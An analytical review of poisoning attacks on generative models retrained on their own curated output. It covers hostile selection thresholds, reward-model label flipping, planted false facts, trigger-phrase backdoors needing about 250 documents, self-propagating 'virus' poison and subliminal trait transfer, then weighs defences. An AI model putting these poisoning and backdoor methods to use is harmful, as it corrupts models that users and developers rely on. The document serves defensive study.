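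Suppose half of a model's output is A and half is B. Honest users give A a weight of 2 and B a weight of 1, and attackers do the opposite. The variance of the honest weight is 0.25, its covariance with the attackers' weight is −0.25, and both weights average 1.5. The average honest weight therefore changes by (1 − 2φ)/6, where φ is the attackers' share of selections. It rises by 0.17 without attackers and by 0.10 with 20% attackers, and falls only if attackers make more than half of the selections. If the model's output is already 90% A, attackers need only about 37% of selections to lower the average, because honest users have little left to gain.

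### Testing the published bounds

Wei and Zhang don't use this exact formula. Their Lemma 3.3 gives an upper and a lower bound on the change instead. The lower bound is

((K − 1)/K) · [(1 − φ) Var(w)/e^{r_max} + φ Cov(w, w̃)/e^{r̃_min}],

where r_max is the highest reward for honest users and r̃_min is the lowest reward for attackers.

This bound fails when the covariance is positive. Suppose the same model has half A and half B, φ is one half, and the "attackers" have exactly the same preferences as honest users. With very many candidates, the lemma's lower bound on the rise in average weight is 0.188, but the actual rise is only 0.167. With pairs, the bound is 0.094 and the actual rise is 0.083.

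The proof first divides by the largest weight when the covariance is positive and by the smallest when it is negative. Its last step wrongly divides by the smallest in both cases, which makes a positive covariance look too large. For the same reason, the printed upper bound is reliable only when the covariance is negative.

The lemma's main conclusion still holds with very many candidates, since the exact formula also shows that the average weight rises whenever the covariance is positive. When people choose between two outputs, however, the average weight can fall even if the covariance is positive. For example, three equally common outputs could have weights 1, 2 and 1.55 for honest users and 2, 1 and 100 for attackers. The covariance is positive because honest users rate the attackers' favourite slightly above average. But in pairwise choices, the attackers' preference for the first output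 over the second also matters, and their choices alone would lower the average honest-user weight from 1.52 to 1.49. If attackers make more than about two thirds of the selections, the average over everyone's selections falls too.

Lemma 3.4 covers loops that start from the reference distribution and mix in reference data every round. In the long run, according to the lemma, the average weight is at least

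E_ref[w] + φ(1 + λ) Cov_min,

where λ is the weight of curated output relative to reference data and Cov_min is the lowest covariance in any round. Wei and Zhang note that this guarantee drops below the reference average when the covariance is negative. They take this to suggest that adding real data isn't enough to defend against attackers.

A lower bound can't show that, because it limits how far the average weight can fall without establishing that it falls at all. The bound is also incorrect, because its proof omits the division by E[w̃]. Subtracting 5 from every r̃ changes none of the attackers' choices, but it divides the covariance by about 148. The lemma would then imply that even a very large group of attackers can do almost no harm. But in the example with opposite preferences, 90% attackers and half reference data, the average weight drops from 1.5 to 1.43 in the first round.

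The suggestion is correct, but for a simpler reason. When the loop starts from the reference distribution, mixing in reference data multiplies the first round's change by the synthetic share η, so it can shrink a loss in that round but can't turn it into a gain.

### When an attack lasts

We need to follow the loop over many rounds to find out whether the attack has a lasting effect, because a negative covariance in one round isn't enough to establish this. Wei and Zhang's update is the two-preference equation that Falahati and colleagues study, with q = 1 − φ and an attacker as the second group, so we can analyse it in the same way as the watercolours and photographs. We calculated the thresholds and final shares below from this model; Wei and Zhang don't report them. The calculations assume perfect training, unlimited data and no reference data.

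Suppose honest users give A a times the weight of B, and attackers give B b times the weight of A. Without attackers, B disappears. To see whether attackers can keep it alive, consider a model that makes almost only A. The average weight is then a for honest users and 1 for attackers, so B's multiplier is

(1 − φ)/a + φb.

B survives if this is above 1, which means

φ > (a − 1)/(ab − 1).

If honest users prefer A by a factor of 2 and attackers prefer B by a factor of 2, the attackers need more than a third of the selections. If the attackers instead prefer B by a factor of 100, about 0.5% is enough. Attackers can choose to favour B this strongly, whereas honest users don't choose how strong their preferences are.

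As with the watercolours, strong preferences help less when there are few candidates. These are the shares of selections that attackers need to keep B alive when a = 2:

| Attackers' preference for B (b) | 2 candidates | 4 candidates | Very many candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 42% | 33% |
| 10 | 29% | 17% | 5.3% |
| 100 | 25% | 13% | 0.5% |
| Unlimited | 25% | 12.5% | any share above zero |

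The last row follows the formula φ > (a − 1)/(aK). A site that shows four images at a time therefore has some protection against a small group of attackers. This protection is weakest where honest users have the weakest preference. If they prefer A by only 10%, single-minded attackers need 2.3% of the selections among four images.

Negative covariance does not always cause lasting harm. With a = b = 2, very many candidates and 20% attackers, the covariance is negative in every round, but the attack only delays A's takeover. Starting from equal shares, B's share takes 17 rounds to fall below 1%, compared with 7 without the attack.

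Negative covariance is necessary for lasting harm when A and B are the only outputs, but not when there are more kinds of output. Suppose 0.01% of a model's outputs are sunsets and the rest are pictures of fog, half of them clear and half blurred. Honest users give sunsets, clear pictures and blurred pictures weights of 2, 1 and 0.9. Attackers make 60% of the selections and use weights of 0.01, 1 and 0.99. Both groups slightly prefer clear pictures to blurred ones, and because sunsets are so rare, this agreement keeps the covariance positive in every round. The average of the honest users' weights rises from 0.95 towards 1, but sunsets disappear and the average never gets near 2. A company therefore can't rule out an attack because its reward is rising. The example also contradicts Wei and Zhang's conclusion that positive covariance makes the reward converge to its maximum.

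### From survival to takeover

Keeping B alive is a modest goal. For B to replace A completely, honest users must be unable to bring A back once it is rare. With very many candidates, this requires

φ > b(a − 1)/(ab − 1).

For a = 2, the threshold is two thirds if b = 2 and just over one half if b = 100. Between the two thresholds, A and B coexist. If the attackers are completely single-minded, B's final share is φa/(a − 1). When a = 2, this is twice the attackers' share of the selections, because honest users also choose B some of the time.

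The number of candidates has a different effect on takeover than on survival. These are B's final shares when a = 2 and attackers choose B whenever they see it:

| Attackers' share of selections | 2 candidates | 4 candidates | Very many candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 30% | 100% | 76% | 60% |
| 40% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

When people choose between two candidates, one output always takes over completely. The attackers' preferred output takes over if they control more than 25% of the selections, while below 25% they achieve nothing. Showing people fewer candidates therefore stops small groups of attackers but helps large ones.

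These results depend on the attackers keeping the same preference throughout. Zhao, Fu and Pham allow rewards to fluctuate from one choice to the next, but leave open how much variation would stop a loop from converging.

### A limit on the damage

An attacker who can change r̃ every round might seem able to do unlimited harm. With very many candidates, there is a limit. Let w* be the highest weight that honest users give to any output, and let A be an output with this weight that the first model can produce. Even if attackers never choose A, honest users multiply its probability by at least

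(1 − φ) w*/E[w]

in every round. If the average weight E[w] stayed clearly below (1 − φ)w*, this multiplier would stay above 1 by a fixed margin, and A's probability would eventually exceed 100%. Attackers with 10% of the selections therefore can't permanently hold the average weight more than 10% below its maximum, however they vary their choices.

The limit applies to the average, so it still allows a worst case in which honest users hate 10% of the output. The limit also assumes that A never disappears by chance, which can happen when each round has a limited number of selections.

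The damage can also fade after the attackers leave. Suppose a = 2, a model starts with equal shares of A and B, and attackers with 60% of the selections always choose B. After ten rounds, A is down to 1.7% of the output. If the attackers then stop, honest users double the odds of A every round and bring it back above half in six rounds. But if the attack continues, A becomes so rare by about round 37 that a batch of 25,000 selections contains only one copy on average. Once a batch contains none, a learner that exactly reproduces its data can never recover A. A shorter attack could also have permanent effects if honest users' tastes adapt to what they see.

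### The attack experiments

Wei and Zhang also tested attacks on image generators. The attacker reverses a limited number of comparisons in a dataset of honest comparisons between pairs of images. A reward model trained on the altered dataset then guides the selections. The attacker chooses the reversals to make the covariance as negative as possible while keeping the altered reward model close enough to the honest one to avoid notice.

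The main experiment used CIFAR-10. Wei and Zhang numbered the ten classes from 0 to 9 and gave each image a reward of 10 minus its class number, so aeroplanes scored 10 and trucks 1. In each of ten rounds, the generator made 50,000 images and the company kept 25,000 for retraining. The attacks reversed 20% of the comparisons.

The average reward rose steadily without an attack but fell steadily under the targeted attack, which led the generator to make mostly the classes that users liked least, such as horses and ships. Image quality did not drop noticeably, so a company that checked only quality could have missed the attack.

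Reversing 20% of the comparisons at random had a weaker and less predictable effect. In one run the average reward rose slightly and then fluctuated, in another it kept rising in the later rounds, and in a third it gradually fell. In theory, random reversals shouldn't change which class ranks highest. If users prefer an aeroplane to an automobile 73% of the time, reversing a random fifth of the comparisons lowers this to 64%, which is still a majority. Errors in training the reward model or the generator therefore probably caused the fall in the third run.

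On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Wei and Zhang compared honest selection with the targeted attack. The average reward again rose without the attack and fell with it. The classifier that assigned the rewards was right only 73% of the time, so these rewards were fairly noisy.

Wei and Zhang also compared several methods of choosing which comparisons to reverse. These are the average rewards on CIFAR-10 after a single round:

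| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| No attack | 6.36 |
| Gradient-based, attacker and target use different reward models | 5.65 |
| Gradient-based, same reward model | 5.60 |
| First simple rule | 5.60 |
| Second simple rule | 5.56 |
| Search over several objectives | 5.47 |

A lower reward means a more effective attack. In the table, the simple rules have, if anything, lower average rewards than the gradient-based methods, and the appendix also notes their lower rewards. The main text, however, describes the simple rules as weaker and cites higher average rewards as evidence. The differences are small, and the paper gives only one value per method, so the ranking is uncertain. The search did best but required much more computation.

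An equal mix of the ten classes has an average reward of 5.5. If the generator started close to this, honest selection raised the average by 0.86 in the first round, and the attacks removed between 83% and 103% of that gain. The attacks therefore mostly prevented improvement in the first round. Only the search pushed the average slightly below 5.5, and the larger losses came from repeated rounds.

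### What the 20% refers to

The measured attacks removed about twice as much of the reward gain as the theory predicts for φ = 20%, so it is hard to read these experiments as a test of that case. With pairs and perfect training, honest selection would raise the average reward from 5.5 to 7.0 in one round. If attackers made 20% of the selections and always took the worse image, the average would still reach 6.4, so the attack would remove about 42% of the gain. With very many candidates, such attackers could remove at most 43%.

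The long-run results don't fit either. With 20% attackers, an aeroplane would still win at least 58% of its pairs against any other class, and aeroplanes would eventually take over. With very many candidates, the limit on the damage would keep the long-run average reward above about 8. In the experiment, horses and ships became dominant instead.

The algorithm in Wei and Zhang's appendix suggests why. In each round, it trains one reward model on the honest comparisons and a second on the altered ones. It then selects images using one model or the other, and never mixes their selections in the proportion φ. In the attacked runs, the second model therefore appears to have made all the selections. The 20% is the share of reversed comparisons in that model's training data.

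The experiments are therefore closer to a setup in which a company trains a reward model on users' votes and then uses it to filter everything. This setup is realistic and can be more vulnerable than training directly on the selected images. If 20% of votes are hostile, they affect 20% of the training set when votes select the images directly, but they can change how every image is scored when votes train a reward model. The experiments show that repeated attacks of this kind can reverse the direction a generator moves, but they don't test the formulas for a loop in which attackers make a share φ of the selections.

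### Poisoning a reward model once

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks on reward models directly, without a retraining loop. The attacker can reverse some of the preference labels in a fixed dataset but can't change the options that people compared. The goal is to promote or demote a particular outcome, such as one harmful answer or a competitor's product, whereas Wei and Zhang's attacker wants to make a model worse for its users in general.

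They measured success by how often the reward model scored the promoted outcome at least as high as the alternatives. In most tests they promoted the outcome that a clean reward model liked least, which should be the hardest case. The best attacks did as follows:

| Domain | Labels reversed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness of a language model's answers | 0.3% | 100% |
| Product reviews, neural network | 1% | 60–70% |
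| Product reviews, neural network | 5% | 100% |
| Product reviews, linear model | 10% | 100% |
| Simulated one-legged robot (Hopper) | 10% | about 90% |
| Two other simulated robots | 10% | just over 50% |

The language-model test used a dataset of about 30,000 comparisons, so 0.3% is roughly 90 labels. Wu, Wang and colleagues attribute the extreme result to the dataset's limited set of prompts and responses. Many of these are identical, so a few labels largely determine how the reward model scores any one answer. They ran this test only once because of its cost, while the other results are averages over five runs. The attacks barely reduced the reward models' overall accuracy, which would make the attacks hard to notice.

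A poisoned reward model also affected the language model trained with it. Without an attack, the language model gave a randomly chosen target response less than 1% of the time. After RLHF with a poisoned reward model, it gave that response 93% of the time when 1% of the labels were reversed, and 99% of the time when 5% were.

The 0.3% in this experiment is lower than almost all the survival thresholds calculated above for a retraining loop, including the 0.5% for b = 100 and very many candidates. The only exception is unlimited preference with very many candidates, where any share above zero is enough. However, the 0.3% and these thresholds measure different things. In the loop model, attackers see a random sample of the model's outputs and make the same share of the selections everywhere. The attacker in Wu, Wang and colleagues' work can choose exactly which labels to reverse, and may control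 most of the labels that matter for the target.

Attackers in a loop could gain a similar advantage by concentrating on one topic. Zhao, Fu and Pham note that, for a model that responds to prompts, their results hold separately for each prompt. The same reasoning applies to the survival thresholds, so the relevant figure is the attackers' share of the selections for the prompt they target. If 0.1% of honest users' selections are for some rare prompt, attackers who add an equal number control half the selections for that prompt while making only about 0.1% of all selections. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so honest selections on related prompts might counteract the attack, or the damage might spread to those prompts.

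Such an attack may not need many people. Wu, Wang and colleagues point out that only 70 annotators produced the roughly 330,000 question-answer pairs in the open safety dataset they used. Four dishonest annotators could have corrupted nearly 6% of it. In Wei and Zhang's setting, the rival must recruit enough people to match a whole population of users, which is harder on a popular site.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses how few preference labels an attacker must reverse in a one-time attack to steer a reward model to a chosen target. It shows that an attacker can often get the same result with fewer reversals than an existing attack uses. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies a similar problem for language models that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Both assume a fixed dataset,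 so their results don't include the effect of a model that generates its own next training set.

Some evidence suggests that attackers can also succeed through ordinary feedback on a language model's own answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a single user who could only write prompts and rate the answers. Training 7-billion-parameter models on this feedback together with ordinary data could make them repeat false claims in other contexts. In the main experiments, hostile feedback made up about 10% of the training examples, a much larger share than one person would normally supply to a popular service.

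## What can an attacker who inserts or alters training data achieve?

An attacker who can add to or alter the training data could plant a false claim, a slogan or a hidden command that no earlier model would have written. This goes beyond choosing among a model's outputs, which lets an attacker promote only what the model already produces. How much harm the planted material does in a retraining loop depends on whether later models repeat it and pass it on.

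### A simple model of planted material

Let s_t be the share of planted material in the model's output after t rounds, including copies that earlier models made. In each round, the attacker supplies a fraction δ of the training data and the developer supplies a fraction c of fresh clean data. The last model's output makes up the rest. If every model reproduces its training data exactly,

s_{t+1} = δ + (1 − δ − c) s_t.

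This equation and the numbers below are our own illustration, not a published result.

With δ = 1% and no fresh data, s_t is 1 − 0.99^t, which reaches 63% after 100 rounds. The attacker supplies only 1% of each batch, but nothing removes what they added before. If half of each round's data is fresh and clean, the share settles near 2%. In general it settles at δ/(δ + c), the attacker's share of the data that comes from outside the loop. If the attacker and the developer each supply 1% of every batch, and the developer's data is clean, the attacker's share eventually reaches half of the output.

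Selection can also limit the share of planted material. Suppose selectors choose from very many candidates and give planted material v times the weight of everything else, and the attacker adds a share δ of new material after each round of selection. Without fresh data, the planted share settles at δ/(1 − v). For δ = 1%, that is 2% if selection halves the material's weight, but 50% if selection reduces its weight by only 2%. If the reduction is 1% or less, planted material eventually makes up all the data.

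| Conditions in every round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% planted, the rest copied | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 1% planted, 1% fresh and clean | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| 1% planted, 50% fresh and clean | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1% planted, selection halves its weight | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If the attacker inserts material only once, and nobody selects or adds clean data, the material's share stays the same on average. Over a very long run, sampling noise would eliminate a 1% share in 99% of retraining loops and spread it to all the output in the other 1% of loops. If selectors prefer the material, it can spread from a single insertion without further help from the attacker.

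A single insertion fades as fresh clean data arrives, at a rate that depends on whether the developer keeps old data. Suppose half of every batch is clean. If the developer discards old data, the planted share halves every round, leaving about a thousandth of it after ten rounds. If the developer instead keeps all the data and every batch is the same size, about a third is left after ten rounds and a ninth after 100, because the original poisoned data stays in the pool and the models keep copying it. This slow decay agrees with Wang and colleagues' theorem for bias that disappears from the incoming data. Their simulations of such bias used similar contamination, a small extra hump that made up a shrinking share of the supposedly real data.

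The weak point of this model is its assumption that a generative model repeats planted material exactly as often as it appears in the training data. A language model might not repeat a few false statements if the correct versions appear many times in its training data. It might also learn a behaviour from very few examples but show it only in response to certain prompts.

### False facts in continued training

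Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, measured how often language models repeat falsehoods after training on different amounts of them. They continued the pre-training of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 well-established facts. The texts imitated news reports, forum posts, encyclopaedia entries and other styles. Some replaced the fact with a plausible falsehood, such as the claim that ice hockey players hit a ball.

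When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the texts were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. According to the paper's abstract, the rate is above 55% whenever at least half the texts are false, but this contradicts the paper's own results.

Roughly a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither the true version nor the false one. Of the rest, between 35% and 50% were false when half the corpus was false. For this kind of corpus, it is therefore a reasonable first approximation to assume that a model copies the corpus's share of false statements exactly, though this somewhat overstates the effect.

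A model's preference on a given fact changed less gradually than the totals suggest, often staying the same for a long time and then flipping between two checkpoints. With only false texts, a shift was visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. Preferences shifted more on common, concrete facts than on specialised ones, although one might expect frequent exposure to the truth to protect a model. When the researchers asked the same questions in Russian, correct answers also became rarer, but the models more often gave an unclear answer than the planted one.

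The texts covered only the tested facts, so 10% in this experiment means 10% of everything the model read about those facts during the update, not 10% of a general corpus. An attacker might reach that share for a topic that few people write about, but is unlikely to for a widely covered fact such as the capital of France. The experiment also stopped after one training run, so it doesn't show whether a second model would learn the falsehoods from the first.

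### When the number of documents matters more than the share

Some attacks should be measured by the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to see how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only after a trigger phrase. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more clean text. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger.

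The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Results were similar for fine-tuning. When the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned examples.

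An attacker who can place a few hundred documents in every round's fresh data could poison each new model directly, without needing the loop to carry anything from one model to the next. This could work even though the documents' share of the data would be negligible by the recursion and would shrink further as the developer's datasets grew.

He, Xing and colleagues (2025) object in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* that research on poisoning often assumes the attacker can access the training data. Developers keep much of their data private and filter what they collect from the web. This objection is strong for attacks that need a large share of the data, but weaker for one that needs 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, equal to about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset. Even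 if filters removed 99.9% of the altered text, more would remain than was needed to poison the 13-billion-parameter model.

When Hillel and colleagues simulated attacks through user ratings, success again depended mainly on the number of hostile ratings. In one test, models choosing between a true and a false statement about financial news chose the false one 34% of the time without an attack and 73% after training on 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. In another test, 200 hostile examples among 2,000 raised the rate for claims about an invented animal from 5% to between 51% and 65%. Another training method, DPO, gave a much weaker effect of about 11%, although the paper calls the two comparable.

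The answers models write without being given options matter more for a retraining loop, and here the attack mostly failed. Asked openly about the invented animal or the financial news, the models went back to their earlier answers, even after training on as many as 2,000 hostile examples. With 5,000 hostile examples in a set of 10,000, they gave the planted answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception, as the models wrote the planted security flaw in 60% of their solutions after only 200 hostile examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than replacing its knowledge. If so, a loop is more likely to pass on bad coding habits than invented facts.

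### Does the poison reach the next model?

Poison can pass from one model to the next in the parameters or in the data. If the developer fine-tunes the previous model, a backdoor may survive in its parameters even if it doesn't appear in the new data. Souly and colleagues tested this with a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor's success rate fell slowly, by an amount that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

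They did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. He and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that preference training can overwrite the effects of poisoning at an earlier stage and that later fine-tuning can dilute them further.

If the developer starts each model afresh, poison can pass from one model to the next only through the training data. To examine this route, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a few thousand examples, 2% of them poisoned. They then had it answer ordinary queries and counted how many answers contained the planted content. The attacks included hostile statements about a politician, a false value for a mathematical constant, praise for one company, and several published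 backdoors.

Most of these attacks worked well on the poisoned model, but almost none of the planted content appeared in the new data. Across the ordinary attacks, the share was between 0% and 0.45%, apart from one case at 1.1%. This is probably because people rarely ask about the poisoned subject. In the query collections that Liang and colleagues checked, at most 0.24% of the queries were related to it. The attacker can't fix this by planting more content, because someone else chooses the queries.

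Given this result, the recursion now predicts that ordinary poison doesn't build up. Suppose a model repeats planted material only a tenth as often as it appears in the training data, which is typical of the stronger results for ordinary attacks. An attacker who inserts 1% every round then ends up with 1.1% of the training data instead of taking over, even without fresh data or selection. After a single insertion, the poison would almost disappear within two or three rounds.

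Liang and colleagues also designed a variant that makes a model add the planted content to answers on unrelated subjects. With the same 2% of poisoned examples, the strongest versions put it in 62% to 88% of the new data, depending on the content. The recursion doesn't account for this kind of growth, in which the content appears far more often in the model's output than in its training data.

One experiment followed both kinds of attack over five generations, fine-tuning each model on data from the previous one. The ordinary attack's success rate dropped sharply after the first generation, while the variant's held steady and even rose somewhat. This is the most direct evidence that a deliberate poisoning attack can sustain itself through repeated retraining.

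The variant's obvious weakness is that anyone who reads the model's answers can easily notice its effects. In one of the paper's examples, the model inserts a political slogan into a letter to an estate agent. Users would presumably pass over many such answers, but the description of the five-generation test doesn't mention people choosing among the outputs. Liang and colleagues measured how well the poisoned training examples escaped an automatic filter, but this doesn't show whether the resulting model's behaviour would escape notice.

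### Traits that survive filtering

Planted content can be invisible in the data. Cloud and colleagues introduced subliminal learning with experiments in which they gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that did not fit the format and trained a "student" model on the rest. Some students then named the teacher's favourite animal when asked for their own, although the filtered data contained only numbers.

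The effect is fragile. As Xie and Hu note, it did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it also depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. Their Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers without the training and in 50% with the most effective add-on size. Much larger add-ons gave little or no effect, and in their experiments the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

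The result also depended on the prompt. The students had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction that tells the model what it is. When Nief and colleagues removed this prompt, the 50% fell to 13%. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also calls the effect brittle, and its experiments cover only teachers and students that start from the same model.

All of this work covers a single step from teacher to student. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended it to ten steps in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to prefer owls and had it write 30,000 number sequences. They kept only the sequences containing nothing but digits and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. That copy then wrote the sequences used to train the next one.

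When asked to choose an animal, the first teachers mentioned owls every time. Students in the first round did so in 56% of their answers and those in the tenth round in 21%, while the original model never did in 300 answers. Under the recursion, the rate should stay the same on average, because the loop had neither fresh data nor selection. The decline probably reflects imperfect copying, since every student starts again from a model with no such preference and has to learn it from a faint signal. The loss per round also shrank, from about 14% in the early rounds to 7% in the later ones. Ten rounds are too few to show whether the trait would vanish or settle at a low level.

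When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth students did not mention owls in any of 180 answers, but their internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as the teachers'. Adding a tenth student's shift to the original model made it mention owls in 19% of its answers, also without the system prompt. A developer who tested these students only without the system prompt would wrongly conclude that the trait had gone. Nobody has tested whether a model that never shows the trait can still pass it on.

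These figures probably overstate what a typical teacher would achieve. Vo and colleagues followed three chains and chose two of the three teachers because a large part of their output passed the filter. Among eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, the share of output that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a chain where almost nothing passed, the trait did not reach the students. The trait was also harmless and strong, so the results may not apply to a trait an attacker would care about.

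### Which experiments close the loop

Most of these experiments stop after one round of training, so they show what an attacker can do to a single model but not how the attack affects later rounds of retraining.

| Work | What the experiment planted | Models in sequence | Change over the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churina and colleagues | false facts | one | not tested |
| Souly and colleagues | backdoors | one, with further clean training in some tests | slow decline |
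| Hillel and colleagues | false claims and insecure code, through ratings | one | not tested |
| Nief and colleagues | preferences hidden in numbers | teacher and one student | not tested |
| Liang and colleagues, ordinary attack | slogans, false claims or backdoors | five | sharp drop after the first |
| Liang and colleagues, variant | the same, added to unrelated answers | five | steady or rising |
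| Vo and colleagues | a preference hidden in numbers | teacher and ten students | slow decline |

Vo and colleagues also describe a study by Roe and colleagues (2026) that retrained models over several rounds on ordinary text in which the trait was visible. The seven traits tested usually weakened or stayed the same. In the few runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse, which should make such growth easier to notice.

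The two multi-generation experiments in the table also leave out the parts of a loop that the recursion suggests matter most. Neither describes adding fresh clean data in later rounds or having people choose among the outputs, and in both the attacker added poison only at the start. So neither the 2% levels in the illustration nor an attacker who adds more poison every round has been tested on language models.

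## Which defences work when the attacker returns every round?

After a one-time attack, a developer can delete the poisoned data or wait for clean data to replace it. If the attacker returns every round, the defence has to work every round, and its side effects accumulate. Researchers have tested few defences under these conditions, so several figures below are calculations for the idealised loop with perfect training and unlimited data.

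### Real data

Real data keeps every output it contains above a minimum share, even under attack. Honest users can therefore still find their favourites after a long attack and make them common again.

Wei and Zhang tested this defence on CIFAR-10 by mixing photographs in varying proportions with images selected under their targeted attack. The class shares moved towards those of the photographs, but not towards the classes users preferred. The same happened in a test with points in eight clusters, where the attack reversed half of the comparisons. Wei and Zhang conclude that a limited amount of real data does not defend against the attack.

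This conclusion is too strong if the aim is to limit harm. The rewards run from 1 to 10, and the photographs average 5.5. With perfect training and half real data, no attack could push the average below 3.25, whereas a loop without real data could fall to 1. But with the same share of real data, honest selection from very many candidates would settle at about 7.7, so a model that stays close to the photographs has learned little from its users. The mixed-data test included only attacked loops, so it doesn't show how much of this shortfall the attack caused.

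Real data can also make a weak attack last longer. Take the earlier example in which honest users give output A twice the weight of output B and attackers, who make 20% of the selections from very many candidates, do the opposite. Without reference data, this attack only delays A's takeover. Now let half of each round's training data come from a reference with equal amounts of A and B. If x is A's share at rest, then

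x = 0.25 + 0.5 · [0.8 · 2x/(1 + x) + 0.2 · x/(2 − x)],

which gives x ≈ 0.59. Without attackers, A would settle at 64%. The attack now costs A five percentage points for as long as it continues, because the reference supplies new copies of B every round and selection never eliminates them.

The final shares of A show both effects:

| Attackers' share of selections | No reference data | 20% reference data | 50% reference data |
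|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 82% | 64% |
| 20% | 100% | 74% | 59% |
| 70% | 0% | 33% | 44% |

Reference data helps most against strong attacks. When the attack is weak, adding it lowers A's share more than the attack does. In the 50% column, the reference data lowers A's share by 36 points even with no attacker.

A better reference reduces this drawback. If it contained 90% A, A would settle at 92% under the 20% attack and at 93% without it. But to build such a reference, the developer would need to find out what honest users like, using a source that the attackers can't influence.

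### Removing suspicious selections

A developer could instead discard selections that look unusual, but honest people also make unusual choices. With the same preferences and 20% attackers, B wins 40% of the pairs that contain both outputs, and two thirds of those votes for B come from honest users. Discarding every vote for B would remove the honest ones too and turn a mild preference for A into an absolute one.

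Filtering users by their voting history works better. Suppose the developer waits until each user has judged 20 such pairs and then excludes anyone who chose B more than half the time. This removes 91% of the attackers and only 4% of the honest users, so the attackers' share of the selections falls from 20% to about 2%.

The same rule would exclude 91% of any honest minority that prefers B two to one. Wei and Zhang warn that outlier detection can remove genuine minority preferences and bias the model. In a loop without real data, the loss could be permanent, because the minority's selections may be the only thing keeping its favourite in the training data.

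Attackers can also adapt to the rule. Wei and Zhang designed their attack to avoid notice. In the voting example, attackers who chose B only half the time would escape exclusion in 59% of cases. They would then be voting at random, which slows honest learning but doesn't reverse it. The rule is therefore useful even when it catches few people, because it forces attackers to behave more like everyone else. It fails against attackers who open new accounts every round, unless new users' votes count only once they have a history.

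### Fewer candidates and caps on each user

As the takeover thresholds showed, having people choose between pairs stops a small group of attackers but helps a large one. If honest users prefer A over B by two to one and attackers always choose B, pairs help the attackers once they make more than a quarter of the selections. A developer who can't tell whether attackers exceed that share can't be sure that switching to pairs will help. Smaller sets do, however, allow a larger synthetic share within the 1/K limit of the convergence proof.

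Even when pairs stop the attackers, learning from honest selectors is slow. If 20% of selectors always choose B, A takes 33 rounds to grow from half of the output to 90%, compared with 7 rounds without attackers.

Capping how many selections count from each account targets attackers who vote very often. Suppose 1,000 honest users make 55 selections each and another 9,000 make 5 each, while 100 hostile accounts make 500 each. The attackers then control a third of all selections. With a cap of 20 per account, their share drops to 3%, and they would need 1,625 accounts to get back to a third.

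This cap also discards 35% of the honest selections, all from the most active users. If those users have unusual tastes or unusually good judgement, the model learns less from them. A cap on total selections does little against attackers who concentrate on one rare prompt, so the developer would need a separate limit for each prompt or topic. Any cap is also less effective when accounts are easy to open. A company that hires real people, as in the attack setting Wei and Zhang describe, is harder to stop than one person with a script.

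### Filtering the training data

Filters select data by its content rather than by who curated it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed one for image models in *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*. A diffusion model computes internal features of an image while removing noise from it. Cai and colleagues noticed that these features separate the classes less cleanly in images from later rounds, so they trained a small classifier once, on the features of real images, to recognise each image's class. In every later round, they scored the accumulated real and generated images by the classifier's confidence in the correct class and trained the diffusion model on the 1,000 highest-scoring images.

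Over five rounds on handwritten digits and celebrity faces, training on the filtered images gave a lower FID than training on a random 1,000 images from the same pool. On the digits, the filter also kept more real images than random sampling did, although it had no labels showing which images were real. The filter needed relatively little computation and storage. Its classifier has 65,000 parameters and used 109 MB of stored features, while training on the whole accumulated set of faces meant updating a 32-million-parameter model on 582 MB of images by the fifth round.

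On CIFAR-10, the filter gave better precision than random sampling and comparable FID, but lower recall, so the images were more realistic and less varied. This is expected from a filter that prefers images a classifier finds easy. A similar preference made the classes increasingly unequal over 20 rounds in Ferbach and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, so five rounds may be too few to show the full effect. The filter also assumes that the set of classes stays fixed.

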